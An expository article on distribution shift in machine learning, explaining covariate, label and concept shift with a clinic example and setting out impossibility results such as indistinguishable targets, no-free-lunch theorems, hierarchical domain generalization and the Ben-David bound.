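# Distribution shift: why no general solution exists, and which assumptions about change make learning possible

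## What distribution shift is and what a general solution would have to do

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data and the one that produces the cases it is later used on. It can occur when a hospital uses a diagnostic model fitted to patients in another city, or when a company trains a spam filter on last year's mail and runs it on this year's. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues called it "dataset shift" in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) and held that it is present in most practical applications. Most work in learning theory leaves it out. Ben-David pointed out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that most statistical guarantees for learning assume that a single fixed distribution generates both the training and the test examples.

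### Inputs, labels and risk

The input X is what the model receives about a case, and the label Y is what it has to predict. In an example from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), the input is a papaya's colour and softness, and the label is whether it is tasty. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label, so it describes both how common each input is and how likely each label is for a given input.

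Take a clinic with one test for one illness. Of its patients, 10% are ill. The test comes out positive for 90% of the ill and for 20% of the healthy. Per 1,000 patients, that gives:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

So 27% of patients test positive, and a patient with a positive test is ill with probability 90/270, or 1/3. (People tend to guess much higher. The healthy are so numerous that their false alarms outnumber the true ones two to one.)

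A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the true label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of a prediction rule f is its expected loss on a stated distribution, R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)], which under this simple loss is the probability of an error. In 1,000 patients, the rule "ill if the test is positive" misses 10 illnesses and raises 180 false alarms, a risk of 0.19. The rule "everybody is healthy" misses 100 illnesses, a lower risk of 0.10. No clinic would use the second rule, because a missed illness does more harm than a false alarm. If the loss is 10 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm, the risk is 0.28 for the first rule and 1.00 for the second. The best rule therefore depends on the loss as well as on the distribution.

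In practice, the learner does not know the joint distribution and has only a sample. The i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption makes that sample useful. Independence means that one patient's result does not change the odds for the next. Identical distribution means that every patient, including future ones, is drawn from the same joint distribution. Whatever is frequent in a large sample is therefore very probably frequent in the distribution too. If a rule's true risk is 0.19, its error rate on 1,000 fresh patients will fall between about 16.6% and 21.4% in 95 samples out of 100, and the range narrows with more patients.

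That calculation applies to a rule chosen before seeing the sample. If the learner picks a rule because it fits the sample, the rule will usually perform better on the sample than it does in general. The allowance for this difference grows with the size of the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner chooses from.

None of it carries over to another clinic. The training data come from the source distribution, P, while the model is used and judged on the target distribution, Q. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk on the target as R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ, where Δ is the difference in risk caused by the change of distribution. Collecting more source data reduces the uncertainty about R_P(f) but does not, on its own, address Δ.

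### Which part of the distribution changes

Probability theory offers two ways to take a joint distribution apart:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

P(Y|X) is the distribution of the label given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the input given the label. In the clinic, the first split uses the 27% of people who test positive and the chance of illness given each result, which is 1 in 3 after a positive test and 1 in 73 after a negative one. The second split uses the 10% of people who are ill and the test's positive rates, which are 90% for ill people and 20% for healthy people. Both splits give the same table, so a statistician can use either as long as nothing changes.

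The choice of split can matter a great deal once something changes, because one factor may change while the other stays the same. Which factor is likely to stay the same depends on how the data came about. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates problems where the input causes the label, such as credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, from problems where the label causes the input, such as diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls predicting effects from causes causal learning, for which P(X)P(Y|X) is the convenient split, and predicting causes from effects anti-causal learning, for which the convenient split is P(Y)P(X|Y). The clinic example is anti-causal. The 90% and the 20% look like properties of the test, which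 might stay the same in another town, while the 1/3 depends on those two rates and on how common the illness is.

Three named kinds of shift follow from the two splits.

| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(Y\|X) | P(X) | More patients test positive, and 1/3 of them are still ill |
| Label shift | P(X\|Y) | P(Y) | The illness spreads, and the test keeps its rates of 90% and 20% |
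| Concept shift | Nothing in particular | P(Y\|X) | Doctors redraw the definition of the illness |

Storkey's opening chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrates covariate shift with a model that predicts lung cancer from recent smoking habits. Setting confounding factors aside, Storkey assumes that a public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits. For label shift, Kellis's MIT lecture *Dataset Shift* uses the example of diagnostic testing when the prevalence of a disease changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates concept shift with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, so the same input calls for a different word in a different place.

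The categories in the table overlap. If the illness becomes more common while the test behaves as before, a positive result means illness more often than one time in three, so label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. Read literally, the definition of concept shift therefore includes most label shift. Under label shift, however, the change in P(Y|X) follows entirely from the change in P(Y) by Bayes' rule, whereas a concept shift need not follow from any other change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the overlap with narrower definitions. They confine covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the input. For concept shift, they require the other factor, P(X) or P(Y), to stay the same. In 2012, they considered it impossible to solve cases where both factors change at once.

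The terminology is also inconsistent. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists prior probability shift, target shift and global drift as other names for label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one definition of covariate shift in which P(Y|X) changes, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same.

The names for types of shift are easy to misapply. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company could easily get blood from sick patients but not from healthy older men, so it used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences. The textbook calls this extreme covariate shift. But practically every older man in the company's data was ill, while many of the men who would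 actually take the test would be healthy. Unless the blood alone determines the diagnosis, P(Y|X) changed as well, so this was not covariate shift in the strict sense.

The learner also can't tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a second clinic reports that more than 27% of its patients test positive, and nobody there has been diagnosed yet. The illness may be more common there, or the mix of patients may differ in a way that leaves a positive patient's chance of being ill at 1/3. Any share of positives between 20% and 90% fits both accounts. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* takes it as a premise of its setting that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. The choice between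 them therefore has to come from knowledge about the clinics. A structural assumption is a statement of this kind about how the target may differ from the source, made before anyone has seen the target.

### What the learner has from the target

Settings also differ in what the learner receives from the target before it has to perform there.

In domain generalization, a learner has labelled data from one or more environments and must produce a rule for a new target environment without seeing any data from it. An environment is a setting with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a year. Kellis describes domain generalization as "not well-posed" without further assumptions or information about the target.

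In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source data and some data from the target, usually inputs without labels. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect. The second clinic can count its positive tests on the first day, long before it knows who is ill. With enough unlabelled inputs, the learner can estimate Q(X), the target's distribution of inputs, as precisely as it likes, but it still has no observations of Q(Y|X).

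Sometimes a few target labels are available. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) study how best to combine a small number of them with a large labelled sample from the source. A few labels provide direct evidence about Q(Y|X), which no amount of unlabelled inputs can provide, but that evidence is weak. If 1/3 of patients who test positive at the second clinic are truly ill and the clinic follows up 20 of them, the observed proportion can easily fall anywhere from about 13% to 54%.

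In the remaining setting, cases arrive in a stream, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of predicting tomorrow's stock price, which is known by the end of that day. In a clinic, the wait for a diagnosis might be months. Shift that unfolds over time is called drift, and late labels are a problem under drift because they describe the distribution as it was when the patients came in.

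### What would count as a general solution

A general solution to distribution shift would be a method that works whatever form the shift takes. To judge whether such a method is possible, we have to say exactly what it would do.

Fix a hypothesis class H containing at least two rules that disagree somewhere (otherwise there is nothing to learn). A general solution is one learner with the following property. For every tolerance ε > 0 and every failure probability δ > 0 there are sample sizes m and n, fixed in advance, such that for *every* source P and *every* target Q, a learner with m labelled cases from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule f satisfying

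R_Q(f) ≤ min R_Q(h) + ε,

where the minimum runs over all h in H. In words: one learner, one sample size, and a risk on the target close to the best that H allows, for all pairs of distributions whatever. For domain generalization, set n to zero.

This is the standard form of a learning guarantee, adapted to two distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines learnability with the same four quantities, ε, δ, m and n, and in one variant it compares the learner's error with a constant c times the best error in H. That variant defines what it means to solve domain adaptation for a given class of problems, and a general solution is the extreme case in which the class contains every pair of distributions.

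A general solution has to fix the sample sizes before the pair of distributions is chosen. If the necessary m could depend on the pair, a hospital that had collected 100,000 records could not know whether it had enough, because the answer would depend on the distributions it was trying to learn about.

Is this too much to ask? It may look like a standard set up in order to fail, but ordinary learning meets it whenever H is finite. With a single yes-or-no test there are just four rules: follow the test, reverse it, call everybody ill, call everybody healthy. Let the learner pick the rule with the fewest errors on m labelled patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rule's error rate on the sample misses its true risk by more than ε/2 is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). Add this up over all the rules in H, and the total is no more than δ once

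m ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε²,

where |H| is the number of rules. When no rule's error rate is off by more than ε/2, the rule with the fewest errors is within ε of the best. For four rules and ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 4,061 patients. That number is good for a clinic where 10% are ill and for one where 60% are, and it is good for a test that works backwards. Nobody has to assume anything about the clinic, except that the patients to come are draws from the same distribution as the 4,061.

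A general solution would make the same promise with that exception struck out. No learner can keep it, because two targets can require opposite predictions and still supply the learner with identical data. (The definition leaves out target labels for a reason. A learner with 4,061 labelled patients from the target clinic would meet the standard without ever opening the source data, and the problem would no longer be one of shift.)

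Two weaker things are often called general solutions. One is a method that often works. Suppose it does well on eight of ten pairs of hospitals. That is worth knowing, and Kellis notes that shift in healthcare data does not always hurt performance. But the result covers only those ten pairs. Estimating the probability that the method will work on an eleventh pair requires assuming that this pair resembles the first ten, which is the i.i.d. assumption applied to hospitals instead of patients.

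The other is a method that works under a stated assumption. Its guarantee holds for every pair of distributions in a smaller class, such as all pairs with the same P(Y|X) or all pairs with the same P(X|Y). Some theorems of this kind are strong. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, take it as clear that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, and ask which assumptions about their relationship are necessary. Such a guarantee does not cover pairs outside its class. Whether the second clinic falls inside the class depends on its patients, its test and its record-keeping, and somebody has to decide this before the diagnoses come in.

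## Why no method can succeed under every shift

The argument against a general solution takes a few lines. It uses nothing about neural networks, and no amount of computing power affects it.

The prediction rule a learner returns depends only on the data it receives. If two targets require opposite predictions but the learner receives the same source sample and the same unlabelled target inputs for each, it returns the same rule for both, and that rule is wrong for at least one of them. A learner that makes random choices may return different rules, but it returns each possible rule with the same probability in both cases, which is all the argument needs.

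Under the definition of a general solution above, such a pair of targets always exists. The hypothesis class H contains two rules, h and g, that disagree on some input x. Let Q_h be the target in which every case is x with the label h(x), and let Q_g be the target in which every case is x with the label g(x). The source can be anything, as long as it is the same for both. The unlabelled inputs from both targets are always x, so the learner's data have the same distribution in either case. H has a perfect rule for each target, but the learner's rule gives a single answer at x, which has risk 1 on at least one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. This holds for all sample sizes m and n, so no choice of them can meet the definition's requirement that the failure probability be at most δ, however small δ is.

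### Flipped labels

A target that repeats one input forever simplifies the proof but is unrealistic for a clinic. Flipping the labels leads to the same conclusion without such a target. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, the distribution of cat and dog pictures stays the same, but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and the correct label for every dog becomes "cat".

Do the same to the clinic. At a second clinic 27% of patients test positive, just as at the first, and there are no diagnoses yet. Either nothing has changed or every label has flipped. The four possible rules then have these risks:

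| Rule | Risk if nothing changed | Risk if the labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the test | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Reverse the test | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Call everybody ill | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Call everybody healthy | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two risks in each row add up to 1, because a prediction that is right under one labelling is wrong under the other. A learner that tosses a coin for each patient has a risk of 0.5 in both cases. No learner can guarantee a lower risk, even though each case has a rule with a risk of 0.10.

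The coding of a label can reverse between datasets even when the illness it records is the same. For example, one hospital's records may use 1 for "ill" and another's may use 1 for "healthy". Someone who knows both codings can easily correct for this, but someone who has only labeled data from the first hospital and unlabeled inputs from the second cannot detect the reversal.

Zhao proves a milder version, in which no label changes anywhere that the source has data. Suppose some set of inputs A has probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target, as when a clinic that has treated only adults sends its model to one that also treats children. Two labelling rules can agree outside A and give opposite labels on A. Both produce the same source data, so if a learner has only that data, any prediction it makes on A is wrong under one of them.

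### Why unlimited source data do not help

In ordinary learning, a learner with enough data can tell two different distributions apart, because large samples from them look different. But even a billion patients from the first clinic couldn't show which version of the second clinic is the real one, because the two versions differ only in the second clinic's labels and both are compatible with the same source. The extra data would only make the description of the first clinic more precise.

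Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, remove sampling error from the problem. In their idealised setting, the learner knows the exact risk of every rule on the source, as if it had unlimited data, and picks a rule that minimises it. They ask which representation, or recoding, of the input the learner should build its rule on. The least useful representation is a constant, which gives every input the same code and so forces the same prediction for every case. Under minor assumptions, they prove that without knowledge of the target, no representation reliably beats the constant one on targets outside the source's support (the set of inputs that the source can produce). For every such target on which a chosen representation does better than the constant one, there are many on which it does worse.

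### How this differs from the classical no-free-lunch theorems

The older "no free lunch" impossibility results in learning theory concern a different obstacle, although people often cite them in discussions of distribution shift.

Wolpert and Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch results in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all 8 histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error of 1/2, including the method of always predicting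 the opposite of what one has tasted so far.

In the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, which doesn't average over tasks, for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly.

Neither version involves a change of distribution. Learning fails because every possible labelling is allowed, so the known labels carry no information about the rest. Restricting the hypothesis class solves this problem. Someone who knows that the oatmeal is either always tasty or never tasty will predict perfectly from the second morning on. The clinic's four rules were such a restriction, and 4,061 patients were enough. Under distribution shift, the restriction does not help, because the proof with Q_h and Q_g holds even for a class of two rules.

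Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish learning algorithms that depend on the data alone from those that also take a model (here, a hypothesis class) as input. Any algorithm of the first kind must have some built-in bias, and none works everywhere. But they argue that many standard methods are of the second kind and can be justified relative to the model. Learning theory then gives a reason to prefer the rule with the fewest training errors over the rule with the most, without claiming that the model is right. Applied to distribution shift, their point implies that a learner needs a third input, some account of how the target relates to the source.

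### Hierarchical domain generalization

In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem about the order in which a learner encounters data. They make the setting as easy for the learner as they can. There is no noise, and one true rule from H labels every input, both in training and afterwards, so no input's label ever changes. The inputs form a countably infinite set, meaning they can be listed like the whole numbers, and every label is 0 or 1.

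A domain hierarchy is a sequence of finite sets of inputs in which each set strictly contains the one before it, and the sets together cover every input. At level n, the learner receives the correct label for every input in the n-th set and must return a rule that is correct on all inputs, including those outside the set. The sets might be populations that a study reaches one after another, or strings of increasing length, as in studies of whether a model trained on short problems can solve long ones.

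How many levels does the learner need? That depends on what one allows the number to depend on, and Yang and colleagues distinguish four goals. For classes with more than two rules, their results are:

| Goal | The sufficient level may depend on | Achievable exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The true rule and the hierarchy | H is countable |
| A2 | The hierarchy only | H is finite |
| A3 | The true rule only | There are finitely many inputs |
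| A4 | Neither | There are finitely many inputs |

For A1 (Theorem 1), the learner puts the rules in a list and always returns the first one that fits every label so far. If the true rule is number 500, each of the 499 rules before it gives a wrong label on some input. Those inputs all appear eventually, and the learner returns number 500 from then on. Conversely, a successful learner must return each rule in response to some finite set of labelled inputs. There are only countably many such sets, so there can be only countably many rules.

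For A2 (Theorem 5), a finite class has only finitely many of these levels along a given hierarchy, so the latest one works for every rule. Conversely, suppose one level works for every rule and the learner has k labels there. No two rules can agree on all k inputs, because the learner would then have to return both rules from the same labels. Since k inputs have only 2^k possible labellings, H has at most 2^k rules.

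A3 and A4 require a level that can be fixed before the hierarchy is known, just as a general solution requires a sample size that can be fixed before the distributions are known. By Theorem 8, A3 and A4 are both impossible on an infinite set of inputs. Theorem 12, the no-free-lunch theorem for domain generalization, states that for any class of more than two rules and any number M, there is a hierarchy along which every learner fails to identify some rule in the class by level M.

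The proof is a pigeonhole argument. Take any three rules from H. There are only two labels, so at least two of the rules agree at every input. There are three possible pairs and infinitely many inputs, so some pair, f and g, agrees on infinitely many inputs. Show M of those inputs first, one per level, and all other inputs afterwards. At level M the learner has M correct labels, which are the same whether f or g is true. It returns one rule, which cannot equal both. The order of the inputs does not depend on the learner, so a single order defeats every learner, even one designed by somebody who knows H.

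Suppose the correct labels for the whole numbers from 1 up follow one of three rules: "always 0", "always 1", or "1 on even numbers, 0 on odd numbers". The training data are the first million odd numbers, from 1 to 1,999,999, all correctly labelled 0. These labels rule out "always 1", but the other two rules fit all million examples perfectly and disagree on every even number. With independent draws from a single distribution, Hoeffding's bound from the previous section gives 3,830 as enough examples to choose among three rules with ε = δ = 0.05. Here, no number of odd examples is enough, because the two remaining rules agree on all odd numbers, though a single labelled even number would show which rule is correct.

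The theorem requires three rules because its conclusion can fail for two. If H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the label of any single input shows which is correct. More generally, if two rules agree on only finitely many inputs, the labels of enough distinct inputs will distinguish them.

### Small errors, and inputs that never appear

Identifying a rule exactly on infinitely many inputs is a severe standard, and in practice a model that is wrong once in ten thousand cases would be good enough. Yang and colleagues show in Proposition 16 that tolerating some error does not remove the difficulty. They measure the learner's error on a fixed target distribution that gives every input positive probability. For any class of more than two rules, there is an error level ε such that, for every M, some hierarchy keeps every learner's error above ε for some rule at level M or later.

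At each input where f and g disagree, the learner's answer is wrong for f or wrong for g. If the target distribution gives these inputs probability Δ, the learner's error under f and its error under g add up to at least Δ, so one of them is at least Δ/2.

For example, if the number n has probability 1/2^n, the even numbers together have probability 1/3. If the learner gets the numbers in their usual order, after ten of them the unseen ones have a total probability below 0.1%, so any rule that fits the labels so far is nearly perfect. If it gets the odd numbers first, after a million of them its error is still at least 1/6 under one of the two surviving rules. So for a fixed hierarchy the error shrinks to zero with no condition on H, but nobody can state the rate without knowing the hierarchy.

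If training inputs are drawn at random from a source with full support, meaning that every input has some chance of appearing, then by Theorem 17 a finite class of rules is learnable for any target distribution. Once the sample contains at least one input from each region where two rules disagree, only the true rule fits. The theorem keeps the labelling rule the same in source and target, which is already a structural assumption. The sample size needed also depends on how rare these inputs are. If one training number in a million is even, about 3 million draws give a 95% chance of including an even number, and if one in a billion is even, it takes about 3 billion. No single sample size is enough for all sources, so even this favourable case does not provide a general solution.

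If the source lacks full support, the guarantee can disappear entirely. By Theorem 18, for any class of at least three rules and any target with full support, there is a source with infinitely many possible inputs on which every learner fails at every sample size. For at least one rule in the class, the learner's error exceeds some fixed ε with probability at least 1/2. For example, if the source draws only odd numbers, the learner can keep seeing new inputs forever without learning anything relevant to the target.

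### Does it matter that real problems are simple?

The obvious objection is that nobody trains a model on a million odd numbers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar objection to the classical theorems. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces it. Nearly all possible datasets have close to the maximum complexity for their length. For a random string of bits, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is less than two in a million. Averaging over all datasets therefore means averaging almost entirely over noise, from which there is nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are different by using trained neural networks to compress the datasets' labels well below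 the length that random labels would need.

They also find that neural networks generally tend towards simplicity. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the columns as pixels and trained an image-recognition network on the result. The network did well even though these "images" had no spatial structure, and a bound based on its compressibility accounted for most of its performance. Even language models with random weights, before any training, produced simple sequences far more often than would be expected by chance. If the world tends to follow simple rules and models tend to learn them, an average over all conceivable worlds is irrelevant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the assumption that all observations are equally possible "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations".

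This objection to Wolpert's average seems right, but the indistinguishability argument needs only two targets, not an average, and both targets can be simple. "Always 0" and "1 on even numbers" can each be written in one line of code. A learner that prefers the shorter program will return "always 0", and if the other rule is true, it will be wrong on every even number. The bounds in Goldblum and colleagues' paper compare a model's training error with its expected error on the same distribution, and the paper itself distinguishes failures on out-of-distribution inputs from the failures that no-free-lunch theorems describe.

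The decisive inputs can be missing in real projects as well as in contrived cases. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that planned to train a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on further images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, so looking for the texture and looking for a roadside gave the same answer in every training image. The detector learned the texture very quickly. A preference for simplicity probably made things worse, since the texture is easier to recognise than a roadside.

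Limiting how complex the true rule can be does not preserve the guarantee, because complexity alone puts no limit on the amount of data required. Yang and colleagues show this in a corollary to their main theorem. The corollary applies to any countably infinite class of rules and any measure of complexity, such as program length, that puts only finitely many rules below each value. For any rate of growth, however fast, there is a hierarchy along which the number of labels needed to tell apart all rules of complexity up to s exceeds that rate for every large enough s.

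A preference for simple rules may still be right most of the time. But saying so means claiming that the rule that holds in the target is usually the simplest one that fits the source. This is a structural assumption about the two distributions, and it can be true of one problem and false of another, as it was for the roadsides.

### Success at an unknown time

A different reply starts from goal A1. The set of all computer programs is countable, so by Theorem 1 there is a learner that finds any computable rule along any hierarchy after finitely many levels, which seems to be a general solution.

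Nobody can tell when the learner has reached the right rule. Yang and colleagues give a class consisting of "always 0" and, for each number i, the rule "1 at i and 0 everywhere else". Suppose the learner lists "always 0" first and the numbers arrive in order. If "always 0" is true, the learner is right from the first level. But at level n, every rule whose single 1 lies beyond n still fits all the data. After a million zeros, the learner outputs "always 0" whether that rule is true or fails at number 1,000,001.

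The result also requires labels to keep arriving until they cover every decisive input. When corrections do keep arriving, one can count mistakes instead of waiting for certainty, and for this class a learner that always predicts 0 makes at most one mistake. A hospital that buys a finished model and uses it without further corrections is limited to the level the training data reached, and it needs to know about that level.

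### The problem of induction

The example of the odd and even numbers is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction. Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting past patterns to continue, since the usual answer, that they always have, relies on the same expectation. *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield's chapter in the 2009 volume on dataset shift edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, treats shift as part of this problem and approaches it through Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" from the 1950s.

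Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is first observed before some future time t and is green, or if it is not observed before t and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. In the terms used here, the observations before t are the source and those after t are the target. The two hypotheses fit the source equally well but conflict about every emerald first observed in the target.

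Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language used to define them. In English, the definition of "grue" includes a date and that of "green" does not. Goodman defined a counterpart, "bleen", which means blue before t and green after. For a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a date, since green things are grue if observed before t and bleen if observed later. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of language. Switching languages changes the length of any program by at most a constant, the length of a translator. This constant hardly matters for a large dataset, but it can easily change which of two one-line rules is shorter.

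Goodman explained the preference for "green" by its history: people have long made successful predictions with colour words, so those words are "entrenched". Corfield thinks the preference depends on more than vocabulary. Mineralogy and optics give us no conceivable way for an emerald's colour to depend on when somebody first looks at it. The same kind of knowledge can count against "green". Green leaves observed in May, June and July support "all leaves observed this year are green" as well as green emeralds support "all emeralds are green". The data have the same form, but nobody expects the claim about leaves to hold in November, because of what people know about trees.

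Corfield also observes that if the time and place of an observation count as inputs, all learning faces covariate shift, because every prediction concerns a new time or place. People usually leave such variables out without thinking about it, as they would leave out fingerprints when predicting how fast somebody can run, but leaving a variable out amounts to assuming that it makes no difference.

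Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree with philosophers who read the no-free-lunch theorems as a radical form of Hume's scepticism. They think Hume's argument and much of the discussion of the theorems share a questionable idea, that induction needs one general principle stating that the world is suited to it. They side with philosophers who hold that each inductive inference rests on particular assumptions about its own subject. On this view, a clinic that adopts a test from another town needs the test to raise false alarms for 20% of healthy people in the new town too, rather than needing nature to be uniform. A laboratory can investigate whether the false-alarm rate is the same.

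## Why similar inputs and a fixed labelling rule are not enough

Assuming covariate shift (a fixed labelling rule) rules out the flipped-labels example, in which the correct answer for a given input changed without warning. But this assumption does not guarantee a low risk on the target, even when the new inputs look much like the old ones.

### The Ben-David bound

The standard tool here is an inequality from the work on learning from different domains by Ben-David and colleagues. For every rule f in the hypothesis class H,

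R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d_H(P,Q) + λ.

The learner can estimate the source risk, R_P(f), from its labelled data.

d_H(P,Q) is a distance between the two input distributions that counts only differences the rules in H can register. Take any two rules in H, and compare how often they disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target. The distance is the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs of rules. (Many papers define it as twice this and then halve it in the bound.) In the clinic, two different rules disagree about everybody, about the patients who test positive, or about those who test negative. The distance is therefore just the difference between the two clinics' shares of positive tests.

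λ is the smallest combined risk of any single rule on both distributions:

λ = min [R_P(h) + R_Q(h)], over all h in H.

It is small only if one and the same rule does well in both places.

Suppose 30% of the second clinic's patients are ill and the test behaves as before. Then 41% test positive, against 27% at the first clinic, so the distance is 0.14. "Follow the test" has a risk of 0.19 at the first clinic and 0.17 at the second. No other rule has a lower total, so λ is 0.36. "Everybody is healthy" has a source risk of 0.10, so the bound on its target risk is 0.10 + 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.60, while its true target risk is 0.30. The bound is loose partly because λ includes errors that no rule could avoid.

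To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the smallest combined risk. On the target, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d_H(P,Q) higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) + d_H(P,Q) + R_P(f) + R_P(h*), which is the right-hand side of the bound.

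Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance. One way is to mark every source input 0 and every target input 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the larger the distance. The number of inputs needed depends on the VC dimension of H, not on the distributions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For rules that put a single cut-off on a single number, it is 1, and with a million inputs each from source and target, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 0.02 at 95% confidence.

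No similar method works for λ. If the second clinic's labels have flipped, every rule's two risks add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound is useless. If nothing has changed, λ is 0.20, twice the risk of calling everybody healthy. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot determine which value is right. Unless somebody collects labels from the target, a low λ has to be an assumption.

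### Covariate shift with a small distance

The flipped labels violated covariate shift, but λ can be large even when the labelling rule is fixed. Ben-David and colleagues show this in their impossibility paper with an example of points on a line.

In one example, 200 points lie on a line and alternate between target and source, starting with a target point on the left. Each distribution is uniform over its own 100 points. Every source point is labelled 0 and every target point is labelled 1. The hypothesis class H consists of the threshold rules, which predict 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 from the cut-off onwards.

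Covariate shift holds, since every point has one label and keeps it. The distance is tiny. Two thresholds disagree exactly on the points between their cut-offs, and because the points alternate, any such stretch holds nearly equal numbers of each kind. The counts differ by one at most, so the distance is 0.01. H even contains a perfect rule for the source and a perfect rule for the target. But they are opposite rules. The best compromise puts the cut-off just after the first target point, which gets one target point right and the other 99 wrong, so λ is 0.99. For points spaced ξ apart between 0 and 1, Ben David and colleagues give the distance as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ. (The exact figures vary slightly with the endpoints and the factor of 2.)

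Their Theorem 2 turns this into an impossibility result. Suppose the source stays as it is and the target's labels are either all 1 or all 0. In both cases covariate shift holds, the distance is 0.01, and the learner sees the same data, so by the argument of the previous section its target risks in the two cases add up to 1. In general, for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, and any distance above zero, there are a source and a set of target inputs within that distance on which every learner fails. Whatever the sample sizes, some labelling consistent with covariate shift gives the learner a target risk of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

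When source and target share no points, assuming that the same input always gets the same label doesn't help. In practice, the assumption helps little more when they do overlap. Suppose each target point has a probability of one in a billion in the source. The supports then overlap, but nine times out of ten, a million source cases will include none of the target points. Ben David and colleagues note that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples. Practically any labels are then consistent with covariate shift.

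Adding the rule "1 on target points, 0 on source points" to H lowers λ to 0, but the sum of λ and the distance stays at 1. This is because the new rule and "always 0" disagree on every target point and on no source point, which raises the distance to 1. In general, enlarging a class never increases λ or decreases the distance.

### Covariate shift with a small λ

Suppose instead that λ is guaranteed to be small, so one rule in H does well on both the source and the target. The labelling rule is still fixed, but the inputs may look quite different. Theorem 1 of the same paper shows that these assumptions are not enough either. The construction in its proof also shows what can go wrong with reweighting, which gives source cases unequal weights so that their inputs resemble the target's.

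The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H is again the set of threshold rules. The source inputs are spread evenly over this range. The label is 1 up to 0.85, 0 from there to 0.95, and 1 above 0.95. No threshold rule fits these labels perfectly on the source, but the best one has its cut-off at 0.85 and is wrong only above 0.95, so its source risk is 0.05. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1.

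In one task the target's labels are all 1, and in the other they are all 0.

| | Target labels all 1 | Target labels all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Target risk of the best source rule | 1 | 0 |
| Target risk after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

The best source rule predicts 0 everywhere above 0.85, so it gets every target case wrong when the target's labels are 1 and every case right when they are 0. Reweighting ignores all source cases outside the last stretch. The remaining cases are labelled 1, so the learner moves the cut-off to 1 and predicts 1 everywhere, which reverses both results. The learner has the same data in both tasks, so it cannot tell whether to reweight.

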